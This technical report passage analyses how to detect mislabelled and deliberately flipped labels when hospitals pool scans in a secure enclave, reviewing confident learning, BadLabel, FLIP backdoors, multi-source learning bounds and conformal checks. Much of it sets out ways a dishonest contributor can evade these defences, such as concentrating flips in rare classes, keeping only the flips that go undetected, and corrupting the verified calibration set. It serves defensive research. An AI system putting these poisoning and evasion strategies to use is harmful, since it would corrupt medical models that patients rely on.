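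Other methods judge whole contributors. For each contributor, *FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) finds the main direction in which each class's features vary, and compares these directions between classes. Mislabelled examples mix the classes, so the directions become more alike. Each contributor sends the server two summary numbers, which the server uses to sort contributors into clean and noisy groups. The method then uses the clean group's class directions to relabel examples at the noisy contributors, but only when two separate tests agree on the new label.

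FedNoRo, an older method, sorts contributors by their losses in each class. According to Gholami and colleagues, the noisy contributors then learn from the shared model's predictions, and their updates count for less.

Sorting works only if some contributors are much cleaner than others. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, all 20 contributors had the same noise rate but made different mistakes. FedNoRo reached 67% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73% for ordinary federated training. FedNed, another method that looks for very noisy contributors, found none in any run.

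FedSIR was designed for symmetric errors, which have no particular pattern to detect. It would also have trouble with a hospital that treats only head injuries and contributes only subdural and epidural scans. Those two classes look alike even when every label is correct, so their directions would probably be similar. The server might then put the hospital in the noisy group because of the patients it treats, and the relabelling step would start changing its correct labels.

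## Deliberate label flipping by one contributor

Methods that learn a hospital's labelling habits assume that the hospital is trying to label correctly. Suppose that the seventh of the ten hospitals, or someone who has broken into its systems, relabels epidural scans as subdural before encrypting them. The scans are real, the enclave runs the approved code, and attestation confirms where the data came from, but the labels are wrong. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a label-flipping attack.

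The attacker is one contributor that chooses which of its own labels to change and what to change them to. It can't read or relabel the other hospitals' scans. It probably knows the detector, because all ten hospitals approve the code before they send any data. It can run that code locally on its own scans to test different flips. It won't learn which flips the enclave caught unless the enclave sends each hospital the flags on its own labels.

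### How chosen errors differ from random ones

In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) separates noise from poisoning by two assumptions. A poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt and has a budget, meaning a fixed limit on the number of errors, whereas under noise chance decides which examples can go wrong and there is no such limit. If each hospital contributes 100 of the 1,000 scans, the seventh hospital's budget is 100 labels.

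The harm a contributor can do by flipping labels depends more on whether they can choose which examples to mislabel than on whether they mean harm. Under random classification noise, each label flips with probability η. Under malicious classification noise, each example is still selected at random with probability η, but an adversary then decides whether to flip its label. Diochnos shows that learning from two classes is no harder in the malicious case, and that η can be anything below one half. But when the adversary can also choose the examples, a fairly small number of flips can ruin the standard method, which picks the model that disagrees with the fewest labels.

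*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) assumes an adversary that inspects the data and then changes fewer than half of the labels. It treats random flips and human mistakes as the work of an adversary without a strategy. A defence that works against the strategic adversary therefore also works against radiologists' mistakes, but good results on those mistakes don't show that a defence will stop an attacker.

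| Premise about ordinary errors | Methods that rely on it | What the seventh hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Within a class, every example has the same risk | Transition matrices | Flip only scans of one kind |
| Wrong labels are scattered, so the network learns the correct ones first | Early loss, AUM, *DivideMix* | Flip many similar scans the same way |
| Correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong label | Highest-probability rule | Concentrate its flips where few other hospitals have scans |
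| Errors don't depend on the detector | All detectors | Keep only the flips that the detector misses at home |

### Flipping part of one class

An idealised case, calculated for this report and not taken from a published experiment, shows how much concentration matters. The dataset has 1,000 images of class a and 1,000 of class b. The attacker relabels a randomly chosen share s of the a images as b, and every other label is right.

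Assume a model that is ideal in Northcutt and colleagues' sense, so it predicts the labels that images of each true class carry. It gives every a image a probability of 1 − s for a and s for b, and every b image a probability of 1 for b. Confident learning's thresholds are then

t_a = 1 − s

t_b = (1,000s × s + 1,000 × 1) ÷ (1,000s + 1,000) = (1 + s²) ÷ (1 + s)

| | s = 0.2 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
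| Flipped labels | 200 | 600 |
| Honest "a" labels | 800 | 400 |
| Prediction for each a image | 0.80 for a, 0.20 for b | 0.40 for a, 0.60 for b |
| t_a and t_b | 0.80 and 0.87 | 0.40 and 0.85 |
| Highest-probability rule flags | The 200 flips | The 400 honest labels |
| Confident joint flags | The 200 flips | The 600 flips |

At s = 0.6, the highest-probability rule helps the attacker. If the code replaced the flagged labels with the model's predictions, all 1,000 images of class a would end up labelled b.

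The confident joint still catches the flips because their probability for b is 0.60, and the 1,000 real b images raise the threshold for b to 0.85. But their probability for a only just reaches its threshold, t_a, since both are 0.40, which leaves no tolerance for prediction error. The same is true at s = 0.2, since in both cases every image labelled a really is an a. If the predictions scatter evenly around 0.40 by less than 0.25, about half the a images fall below t_a and pass no threshold, so the code flags roughly 300 of the 600 flips. Scaling the counts raises the estimate to 300/1,300 × 1,600, or about 369. Pruning by class would remove that many flips and leave 231.

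Because s is a share of the images that look alike, not of the whole dataset, one hospital in ten could reach s = 0.6. If the seventh hospital is a trauma centre that supplies 60 of the 100 epidural scans, it can do so by changing 6% of the pooled labels. In a collection with only 20 epidural scans, 12 flips could be enough.

The attacker also has no reason to flip labels at random. Suppose the 1,000 a images come in two kinds, 600 of one and 400 of the other, and the attacker flips all 600 of the first kind. A model that can tell the kinds apart learns that the first kind is b and the second is a. Every label then fits the model's prediction perfectly, so neither rule flags anything, even though the attacker flipped as many labels as before.

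A few correct labels don't necessarily help. If another hospital has 10 of those 600 images and correctly labels them a, the model gives all 600 a probability of 0.98 for b. The highest-probability rule flags the 10 correct labels. The confident joint counts neither the correct labels nor the flipped ones, because t_b is now 0.99.

### Flips that no program can detect

If one contributor supplies every image of some kind, its flipped labels can be indistinguishable from honest ones. Suppose only the seventh hospital treats newborns, and it sends 50 newborn scans with a bright patch, all labelled "no bleed". The patches may be bleeds that the hospital has deliberately mislabelled, or they may be a harmless feature of newborn heads that it has labelled honestly. The enclave receives the same files either way, as with the 1,000 look-alike scans earlier. A model trained on adults may well predict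 "bleed", but that is evidence against the hospital only if bleeds and harmless patches look the same in newborns as in adults.

Learning theorists use this kind of argument, which Diochnos calls the method of induced distributions, to prove limits. They construct two candidate truths and an attack that makes the data look the same under both. In the classic result, by Kearns and Li, the attacker gets the chance, with probability η for each example, to replace both the image and the label.

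Suppose the two candidate truths disagree only about one kind of image, which makes up a share ε of the data. At every opportunity, the attacker inserts an image of that kind with the wrong label. Honest images of the kind arrive at a rate of (1 − η) × ε and false ones at a rate of η. The two rates are equal when

η = ε ÷ (1 + ε)

The labels on that kind of image then split evenly between the two candidates, whichever is true. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error of ε. Solving for ε gives η ÷ (1 − η), the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee. If one hospital in ten is corrupt, this is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%, and more data doesn't lower it. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) also cites a limit for an attacker who sees the whole dataset before choosing a share α of it to corrupt. No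 algorithm can then reliably achieve an error below 2α, which is 20% when α is 10%.

These attackers are stronger than a hospital that can only change labels. If all ten hospitals sent random samples of the same patient population, the seventh would hold about a tenth of each kind of scan, and its flipped labels would be a minority within every kind. It becomes dangerous if it has an unusual mix of patients or can choose which scans to submit, and attestation doesn't control either of these.

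### Attacks on loss-based detectors

Loss-based detection depends on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) chooses flips that reverse this order. It changes the labels of clusters of clear images far from the boundary between classes, whereas human errors tend to fall on ambiguous images near it. The wrong labels therefore form a pattern of their own. After five epochs on CIFAR-10, the wrong labels tended to have a lower loss than the correct ones, and the two groups later became almost indistinguishable by loss.

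The researchers tested eleven methods designed for noisy data on these labels. With 40% random errors, they reached 75 to 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 40% BadLabel errors, the methods reached 48 to 66%, and seven of the eleven did worse than ordinary training with no protection. The table gives some of the results, showing the best test accuracy from any epoch.

| Method | Random flips | Flips near class boundaries | BadLabel flips |
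|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
| *DivideMix* | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| ProMix | 97.0% | 91.3% | 48.4% |
| SOP | 95.6% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 89.7% | 86.7% |

A hospital that contributes a tenth of the data could not corrupt 40% of it. The damage was much smaller when 20% of the labels were flipped, which is still twice as many as that hospital could flip. DivideMix's accuracy fell to 85%, from 96% with random flips, and ProMix's fell only from 97% to 95%. The attacker could also choose labels from the whole dataset, while a hospital can choose only from those on its own scans. However, a single hospital could easily corrupt 40% of the labels in a rare class.

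Robust DivideMix, in the last row, is the researchers' own remedy. They found that, early in training, the planted labels had a low loss, but a small adversarial change to the labels raised it more than it raised the loss of correct ones. Using this difference to select examples recovered most of the lost accuracy at 40%. It did not help against 20% BadLabel errors on CIFAR-100, where both versions of *DivideMix* reached about 65%. Against 40% ordinary asymmetric errors on CIFAR-10, it did worse than the original, reaching 87% compared with 94%. The hospitals would therefore have to decide whether to expect an attacker before approving either version.

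### Cleaning the data before training

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu tested a defence against deliberate flips well before BadLabel, in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018). They attacked a linear classifier by flipping the labels that did it the most harm. Flipping 20 of the 100 training labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. Their defence gives each example the most common label among its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree. This brought the error back to about its original level on the breast-cancer and spam data, and close to it on the digits. When there was no attack, the defence made the classifier slightly worse.

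The defence needed a small trusted set of examples to choose the number of neighbours. It also assumed that the flips would stand out among honest labels. In the calculation with s = 0.6, an average of six of the ten nearest neighbours of an image of class a carry the label b, so the rule would change most of the remaining honest labels to b. Paudice and colleagues left attackers who avoid detection or collude for future work.

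Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied the first of these problems in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Adding false examples equal to 3% of the clean data raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, even though filters removed suspicious examples before training. They tested five kinds of filter, including ones based on training loss and on distance to the nearest neighbours. The older attacks they tried all failed against these filters because their designers had not taken filters into account.

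The new attacks succeeded because the false examples worked in combination. An isolated false example is far from its neighbours, but several placed together are close to one another. Together they can also shift the model so that their own loss is low. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, and that a defence against an attacker has to allow for coordination. One hospital's deliberate flips are coordinated by definition, unlike a radiologist's slips, which are mostly independent.

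Their attacker could invent examples as well as labels and knew both the clean training data and the test set, advantages that a label flipper lacks. The classifiers were also linear, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much a modern image network would be affected.

### A test of confident learning against chosen flips

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study a case closer to the hospitals' problem. They ran confident learning and other checks against FLIP, an earlier attack that changes only labels. FLIP plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain faint pattern. On CIFAR-10, changing 3% of the labels made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the pattern as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three points.

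Dey and Islam deleted the same number of suspicious images with each method, around 6% of the data, and retrained the network. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

| Method used to choose deletions | Trucks classified as deer | Dogs classified as cats |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 51% | 67% |
| Labels of the nearest neighbours | 9% | 54% |
| Distance to class averages | 0.2% | 26% |

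A model trained on clean labels already mistakes 6% of the dogs with the pattern for cats, so the figures in the last column could not have fallen to zero. Confident learning still left much of the attack in place, even though its AUC for detecting the dog flips was 0.959. Distance to class averages had a slightly lower AUC, 0.951, but reduced the attack far more. AUC measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, whereas deletion affects only the most suspicious few thousand.

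Filtering by the trained network's loss did much worse. To catch 90% of the flips, it would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck case and 29,393 in the dog case.

All the deletions in the table used features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. For the dog flips, comparing each label with those of its nearest neighbours gave an AUC of 0.967 with DINOv2's features but only 0.546, hardly better than chance, with features from the network trained on the flipped labels. The same network trained on clean labels gave 0.995, so the flipped labels had spoiled the features. The hospitals could run a public network like this inside the enclave, but Dey and Islam warn that DINOv2 had learned from web pictures resembling CIFAR-10 and that its features might not group medical scans usefully.

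They also tried an attacker who knew which check the defender used. Measuring distance to class averages, the best method in the table, then found 1.4% of the dog flips, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. But choosing flips that would avoid detection removed most of the attack's effect. The attack worked 14 to 24% of the time after the defender deleted 5% of the data, and only four or five points more often without any deletions. Catching more flips also no longer helped much. One defender caught 45% of them and another 28%, yet their models differed by about two points. A more capable attacker might do better, since this one chose which labels to flip but not what to change them to.

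How similar the two classes are probably matters for the hospitals. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class an attacker could relabel as another without most of the neighbours disagreeing. The count was zero for trucks relabelled as deer and 265 for dogs relabelled as cats. In the three pairs they tested with a count above zero, about a quarter of the attack survived. As a pair, epidural and subdural bleeds are surely more like dogs and cats than trucks and deer.

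### Keeping the hospitals' data apart

The experiments described so far treat the training data as one pool. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the classic limits no longer apply if the learner uses information about which source sent each example. As long as fewer than half the sources are corrupt, the learner can approach the best possible error as each source provides more data, no matter what the corrupt sources submit.

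Their method has three steps:

1. For every pair of hospitals, find the model whose error rates on the two hospitals' data differ most. That difference is the discrepancy between the hospitals.
2. Trust a hospital if its discrepancy is below a threshold for at least half of the other hospitals.
3. Pool the data from the trusted hospitals and train on them as usual.

Suppose the seventh hospital flips 30 of its 100 labels. A model that reads scans correctly has an error of 30% there and almost none elsewhere, so the discrepancy is about 0.30 and the code excludes the hospital. If it flips only 3 labels, the code will probably keep it, but the flips can do little to increase the overall error. The method needs an honest majority because a corrupt hospital that resembles half of the others must then resemble at least one honest hospital.

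For N sources with m examples each, of which k are honest and a share α is corrupt, the bound is

error above the best possible ≤ 2r(km) + 6α × r(m)

and it holds with a chosen high probability. Here r(n) is the most by which an error rate measured on n honest examples is likely to miss the true rate, for any model under consideration. (The full version adjusts each r slightly for the chosen probability.) The first term is the cost of learning from the honest data alone. The second is the price of not knowing which data are honest, and it disappears when no source is corrupt.

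In many settings r(n) shrinks as 1/√n, so the bound behaves like

1/√(km) + α/√m

For ten hospitals with one corrupt, this is (0.33 + 0.10)/√m. An honest hospital on its own would have 1/√m, so joining the group is worthwhile despite the attacker. These figures leave out constants, which make the bound much weaker. At a probability of 95%, the parts of the bound that don't depend on the type of model add up to 0.63 with 100 scans per hospital and 0.06 with 10,000. A large network would add a good deal to that.

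#### Why merging fails

A second theorem covers any learner that merges the data first, however robust its training is afterwards. For some kinds of data and some attacks, its error exceeds

α ÷ (8 × (1 − α))

with a probability above 5%, no matter how many examples each source has. With one corrupt hospital in ten, that is 1.4%. The figure is small, but more scans will not reduce it. Merging discards the fact that the odd examples all came from one place, and without it the learner faces the same ambiguity as in Kearns and Li's argument. Confident learning and loss-based detection on pooled scans both merge the data in this sense. Avoiding it takes only one extra column in the enclave, with the number of the hospital that sent each scan.

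Recruiting more hospitals does not remove the attacker's influence if the share of corrupt hospitals stays the same. Konstantinov and colleagues show that the error can then remain above α/(8m) however many hospitals take part, where α is the corrupt share and m is the number of scans from each hospital. Each hospital needs to supply more scans, which is difficult when the scans show rare bleeds.

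#### The shared distribution

The positive result assumes that all honest hospitals draw their scans and labels from one distribution, but real hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and labelling conventions. Suppose 10% of scans show epidural bleeds at a typical hospital and 20% do at an honest trauma centre. A model that misreads every epidural bleed and no other scan has an error of 10% at the typical hospital and 20% at the trauma centre, a discrepancy of 0.10. A hospital with typical patients that flips 10 of its 100 labels also has a discrepancy of 0.10, so any threshold that lets in the trauma centre also lets in the attacker.

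According to Konstantinov and colleagues, Qiao proved in 2018 that this difficulty is fundamental. If honest sources have different mixes of images but agree on how to label them, a learner can build a reliable separate model for each source, but not a single reliable model for all of them, which is the kind the ten hospitals want.

Results from honest hospitals can also differ by chance. If a model misreads 10% of scans everywhere, its measured error rates at two honest hospitals with 100 scans each will typically differ by about four percentage points. The threshold has to allow for this, and for the larger difference on whichever model the two hospitals happen to differ on most. Finding that model for each of 45 pairs of hospitals would also take a great deal of computation, which the theory does not account for.

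A small overall error doesn't protect a rare class either. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training set, made a model classify 96% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, perhaps because the original model already recognised few trucks. Even losing the whole class could have lowered accuracy by only about three points, because trucks made up about 3% of the data. If 2% of the scans in a collection are epidural, an attack that stopped the model recognising them would lower accuracy by at most two points.

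Simpler methods judge contributors by their results. *AntiFLipper* (2025), designed for federated learning, compares the accuracy each contributor reports with the accuracy expected from its mix of labels. It has limited ability to detect attackers who falsify their reports when contributors have very different label mixes. The split version of the label-swap audit by Li, Fan and colleagues also relies on an honest owner.

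### Tracing a mistake back to a hospital

CalTrain, the enclave system, traces a model's mistakes to its training data instead of trying to find flipped labels in advance. Gu and colleagues designed it for groups that may include malicious or careless contributors, or honest ones whose computers an attacker has taken over. After training, an enclave stores each example's label and contributor, a hash of the data, and a fingerprint consisting of the example's features in the trained network.

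Suppose a clinic uses the model on a patient with an epidural bleed and the model classifies it as subdural. Once a doctor notices, the clinic computes the scan's fingerprint and searches for the closest fingerprints among training scans labelled "subdural". If most of the closest matches came from the seventh hospital, investigators ask it for the original scans. The hashes prevent it from handing over different ones. A radiologist can then check whether the labels were wrong.

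Gu and colleagues tested the search on a face-recognition model with a planted backdoor. For one manipulated test picture, all nine of the closest training pictures were planted. For another, three of the nine were mislabelled but not planted. The researchers inspected the original training data for that person and found that 24.3% of the 1,000 pictures were clearly of someone else, while another 26% were no longer available. The search can therefore find careless labels as well as malicious ones, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The paper illustrates the method with example searches and does not measure its precision or recall.

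The fingerprints come from a network trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam found that such a network's features are a poor basis for checking a label against its neighbours. But CalTrain searches only among examples that share the label the model wrongly predicted, and there the trained network's features may be an advantage. When Dey and Islam used clustering to try to separate the planted "cat" labels from the rest of the cat class, the AUC was 0.903 with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's, because only the poisoned network had learned the attacker's pattern.

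CalTrain can't trace an error until someone notices a wrong prediction and knows the right answer, which for a missed bleed may be too late for the patient. If the seventh hospital isn't allowed to show its scans to anyone outside, the trace can identify only the hospital, and the hospital's staff would have to recheck the labels.

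## Checks that can stand in for a human reviewer

CalTrain's search still ends with a radiologist rechecking scans. Code in an enclave can instead test flags by planting errors of its own, comparing the flags with a small set of verified labels, retraining without the flagged scans, or running a second model over them. Researchers developed all these checks on data they could open, so the results apply in the enclave only to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

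### Planted errors

The simplest check measures recall. The code picks 50 scans at random, changes their labels, runs the detector, counts how many of the 50 it flags, and then restores the labels. If the count is 40, the estimated recall is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. A few of the 50 labels may have been wrong already, but at a noise rate of 5% this hardly affects the result.

Recall on planted errors doesn't show what share of a detector's flags are correct. Suppose the detector finds 80% of the planted errors and also flags 6% of the other scans. If natural errors were as easy to find as planted ones, at most 0.06 ÷ 0.80 = 7.5% of the other scans could be mislabelled, because more errors would have produced more flags. But it's also possible that none of them are mislabelled and all of those flags are false.

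An estimate of 80% would be too high for natural errors, which are usually harder to find than random ones. Li, Fan and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the photographs in a collection of 1,000 species. Their audit found 97% of the errors when the wrong label was a random species, but 49% when it was a related species. When they used single human labels from CIFAR-10H, the audit found 39% of the errors on images where at least nine in ten people chose the true class, but only 11 to 18% on the more confusing images. The hospitals could plant more likely mistakes, such as "subdural" on epidural scans, but the code would still have to predict which scans a radiologist would misread.

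The check doesn't protect against the seventh hospital. That hospital can keep only the label flips that the detector misses in its own tests, without knowing which labels the code will change, and recall on the planted errors will still be 80%. If each hospital planted its own errors before sealing the data, a dishonest one could also choose obvious mistakes to make the detector look better than it is.

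#### Threshold samples

Planted errors can also set a detector's cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues do this for the area under the margin (AUM), the average lead of a label's raw score over its closest rival during training. For N examples in c classes, the procedure is:

1. Choose N ÷ (c + 1) examples at random and label them with a class that does not exist. These are the threshold samples.
2. Train a network with an additional output for the fake class, and stop before the learning rate first drops.
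3. Find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUM, and flag every other example at or below it.
4. Repeat with different threshold samples, to judge the examples that served as threshold samples the first time.

The network can learn a fake label only by memorising the example, so threshold samples behave much like mislabelled ones. A random real label would be less reliable because it might correct an existing mistake. The fake class gets enough samples to be about as large as the average real class, which means 250 of the hospitals' 1,000 scans. The two shortened runs together take about as long as one normal run.

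On CIFAR-100, Pleiss and colleagues deleted different numbers of images in order of AUM and retrained each time. Test error was lowest when they deleted about as many images as the 99th-percentile cut-off would remove. Using the 90th percentile instead changed the error by only 4% in relative terms, so the hospitals could approve the default without tuning it.

Threshold samples imitate scattered errors, and the cut-off is too low when many similar examples have the same wrong label. Consider an idealised network whose probabilities match how often each label occurs. If a share s of look-alike scans carries one particular wrong label, and s is below one half, the margins are

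flipped label: log(s ÷ (1 − s))

threshold sample: log(1 ÷ (c × (1 − s)))

The flipped label has the higher margin once s exceeds 1/c, which is one third with three classes. A hospital that supplied 40 of 100 similar epidural scans and relabelled all 40 as subdural would exceed this threshold.

Real networks tolerate somewhat more mislabelling than the formula implies, because the cut-off is near the top of the threshold samples' range rather than at their average. The formula gives a limit of 10% for CIFAR-10, but the method still worked well when Pleiss and colleagues relabelled 20% of each class as the next class. Deleting the flagged images cut the test error from 23.7% to 10.3%. At 40%, recall was low, and deletion reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%.

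### Guarantees from verified labels

With a small set of verified labels, the code can limit the share of false flags. It can use a method that Jin and Candès (2022) developed in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for tasks such as picking promising drug candidates from a large library. The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the share of wrong selections averaged over many repetitions. Here, the code selects scans whose labels are probably wrong, and a false discovery is a flag on a correct label.

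Suppose each hospital draws ten scans at random from those it is about to seal. It keeps their original labels, and two radiologists establish whether each label is right. These 100 scans are the calibration set. A model that has trained on neither the calibration labels nor the labels under test gives every scan a suspicion score, such as one minus its self-confidence. With n calibration scans, the conformal p-value of scan j is

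p_j = (1 + number of correctly labelled calibration scans more suspicious than j) ÷ (n + 1)

This is the simplest version of Jin and Candès' formula, for scores without ties. A small p-value means few correct labels look as suspicious as this one.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then chooses the cut-off. For m scans and a target rate q, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k ÷ m. It flags the first k scans. Here is an invented case with 99 calibration scans, ten scans to test and a target of 20%:

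| Rank k | More suspicious correct labels | p-value | Limit, 0.2 × k ÷ 10 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | No |
| 4 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 30 or more | 0.31 or more | 0.12 to 0.20 | No |

The largest rank within its limit is 4, so the code flags the first four scans, including the third.

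A confident prediction for each scan would not give the same protection, because wrong labels are rare at the hospitals. Jin and Candès tried selecting molecules active against HIV from a set in which only 3% were active. When they selected the molecules that a calibrated model predicted to be active with 90% confidence, about four in five selections were wrong. Even at 99% confidence, more than a third were wrong.

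The guarantee requires many verified labels. No p-value can be smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the procedure flags either nothing or at least m ÷ (q × (n + 1)) scans. With 1,000 sealed scans (m), 100 calibration scans (n) and a target of 20% (q), that minimum is 50. All 50 would have to look more suspicious than every correctly labelled calibration scan. Only about 50 sealed labels are wrong in total, so the code would probably flag nothing. With 1,000 calibration scans, the minimum falls to five.

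The calibration set is useful even then, because it also provides an estimate of the noise rate, which the observed labels alone can't. If 5 of the 100 labels turn out to be wrong, the noise rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. In effect, the hospitals did part of the human review before they sealed the data.

#### The share of false flags in one dataset

A false discovery rate of 20% is an average over many possible datasets, and the hospitals have only one. Even if all 1,000 sealed labels are right, an average of about ten scans will look more suspicious than all 100 calibration scans, and about one time in ten there will be 24 or more.

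Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the share of false flags that actually occurs. They use the fact that the ranks of calibration and test scans follow a known distribution, whatever the data look like. The code can therefore draw random numbers in place of the scores, repeat this many times, and find a curve G(t) that the share of p-values up to t rarely exceeds. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the following then holds for every cut-off t at once:

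share of false flags ≤ m × G(t) ÷ number of scans flagged at t

If m × G(t), the bound on the number of false flags, is 30 at some cut-off and the code flags 60 scans there, at most half of the flags are false. In an experiment on pairs of drugs and their targets, the bound held at every cut-off in 92 of 100 runs; it was meant to hold in 90. Because the bound has to hold at all cut-offs at once, it can be loose at any single one.

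*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) also lets the user choose a cut-off after seeing the data. The method estimates the share of false flags in each possible selection. On average, the actual share divided by the estimate is at most 1, although the estimate can still be too low for a particular dataset. The user can express their preference as a formula, such as the number of flags times the estimated share that are right. This would suit an enclave, where the code has to make the choice.

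#### Who verifies the verified labels

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration scans and the sealed scans are like random draws from the same pool. If a hospital verifies only its clearest scans, correct labels on difficult scans will look more suspicious than anything in the calibration set, and the code will flag too many of them. Song and colleagues leave handling differences between the two sets to future work.

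The seventh hospital can disable the check by submitting five obviously wrong labels to the calibration set and vouching for them as correct. Almost every sealed scan then has a p-value of at least 6 ÷ 101, and the code can't flag any scans unless it flags nearly 300. The other hospitals can't catch this, because they can't look at those five scans either.

*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) applies the same statistics to whole contributors. It tests whether more than a set share of a contributor's data, such as 10%, comes from outside the expected distribution, and it limits false positives across contributors. In experiments on retinal images, the tests stayed within their error limits. However, a hospital with an unusual scanner might fail such a test even if all its labels were correct.

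### Retraining without the flagged scans

Another check is to delete the flagged scans, train again and see whether accuracy on held-out scans improves. Training a separate model after deleting the same number of randomly chosen scans shows how much of the change is due to having less data. Li, Fan and colleagues did this in 22 combinations of networks and noisy labels. Deleting the examples their audit flagged raised test accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while deleting as many random examples changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points.

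The hospitals should draw the random scans from the same classes and hospitals as the flagged ones. If most flagged scans are epidural, deleting scans purely at random would leave a different mix of classes than deleting the flagged ones, and the comparison would partly measure that difference.

Gains are much smaller when most labels are right. The researchers who introduced confident learning used it to flag ImageNet images, then deleted the flagged images 20% at a time. A ResNet-18 trained on up to 10% fewer images did slightly better on average than one trained on all of them, and nearly always better than one trained after random deletion. They plotted whichever version of confident learning did best at each step, which slightly overstates the method's benefit. When Pleiss and colleagues deleted 2.7% of ImageNet, the error went from 24.2% to 24.4%.

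#### Why higher accuracy does not confirm a flag

Li, Fan and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing what to delete, over 11 of their settings:

| Flags from | Deleted labels that were wrong | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| Highest loss | 75.3% | 85.8% |

About 63 of every 1,000 labels deleted using the audit were correct, compared with 154 using confident learning, yet the retrained models were equally accurate. Retraining measures the combined effect of all the deletions, so it can fail to reveal a hundred mistaken deletions that don't reduce accuracy.

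Deleting labels that the experimenters counted as right can even lower test error. Pleiss and colleagues randomised 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels and reached a test error of 34.5% after deleting the examples their method flagged. A network trained on exactly the labels they had left unchanged reached 35.5%. They suspect that their method also removed ambiguous images and errors already present in CIFAR-100, two cases that a radiologist would want to tell apart.

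#### Noisy test labels

The hospitals would have to measure accuracy on held-out scans with labels from the same radiologists. With two classes and test labels that are wrong at random at a rate e, measured accuracy is

e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

At e = 5%, random label errors shrink a true gain of two points to a measured 1.8, which is tolerable. Systematic errors can reverse the result. Suppose 20 of 200 held-out scans show thin bleeds, and the radiologists labelled 14 of them "no bleed". A model that recognises all 20 bleeds matches 6 of those 20 labels, while a model that misses them all matches 14. If the models do equally well on the other 180 scans, the better one scores four points lower.

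Test sets can contain enough labelling errors to hide any gain from cleaning the training data. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked two test sets for translating English sentences into formal logic and found annotation errors in about 42% of the items in each. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of language models by 11 to 23 points.

Small test sets add to the problem. With 200 held-out scans, classifying one scan differently changes accuracy by half a point, which is more than the gain from cleaning CIFAR-10H.

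A dishonest hospital can also exploit the test labels. If the seventh hospital supplies 12 of the 20 held-out epidural scans and labels them all "subdural", a model that has learned the hospital's flipped labels is marked correct on those 12. Deleting the flipped labels from the training data would then appear to make the model worse. Reporting accuracy separately for each hospital would reveal this pattern, but it wouldn't show which hospital's labels are correct.

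### A second model as reviewer

A model that has never trained on the hospitals' labels can't have memorised their mistakes. *AutoVDC* (2025), for example, uses vision-language models to clean image datasets. Such models take images and text, so a model could compare a scan with the words "epidural bleed". The hospitals can't send the scans to a company's servers, so they would need a model whose weights they can load into the enclave.

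Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, use CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, in this way. Their score adds up three distances:

- the distance between the image and its own label in CLIP's feature space
- how far the label is from the labels of the most similar images
- how far the image is from the images with the most similar labels

The second and third terms of *LEMON*'s score give less weight to neighbours that look mislabelled themselves. On three of four classification datasets, *LEMON* beat the other detectors that need no training, by up to 3.4 points of AUC. A few hundred examples with known label errors may be enough to tune it, and fixed settings did nearly as well. That makes it a practical choice for an enclave if CLIP's features can distinguish one kind of bleed from another, but CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, which are poor preparation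 for that task.

#### How often model reviewers agree with people

Recent studies report high agreement between language models and human labels, but the percentages need careful interpretation. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers to factual questions and found 95.3% agreement. The model accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The comparison also left out 147 answers that the model first rejected and then accepted on a second look, which were some of its least stable judgements. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model matched human labels for hate speech on 86.4% of one set of texts and 87.6% of another. On the first set, its most common mistake was calling harmless text hateful.

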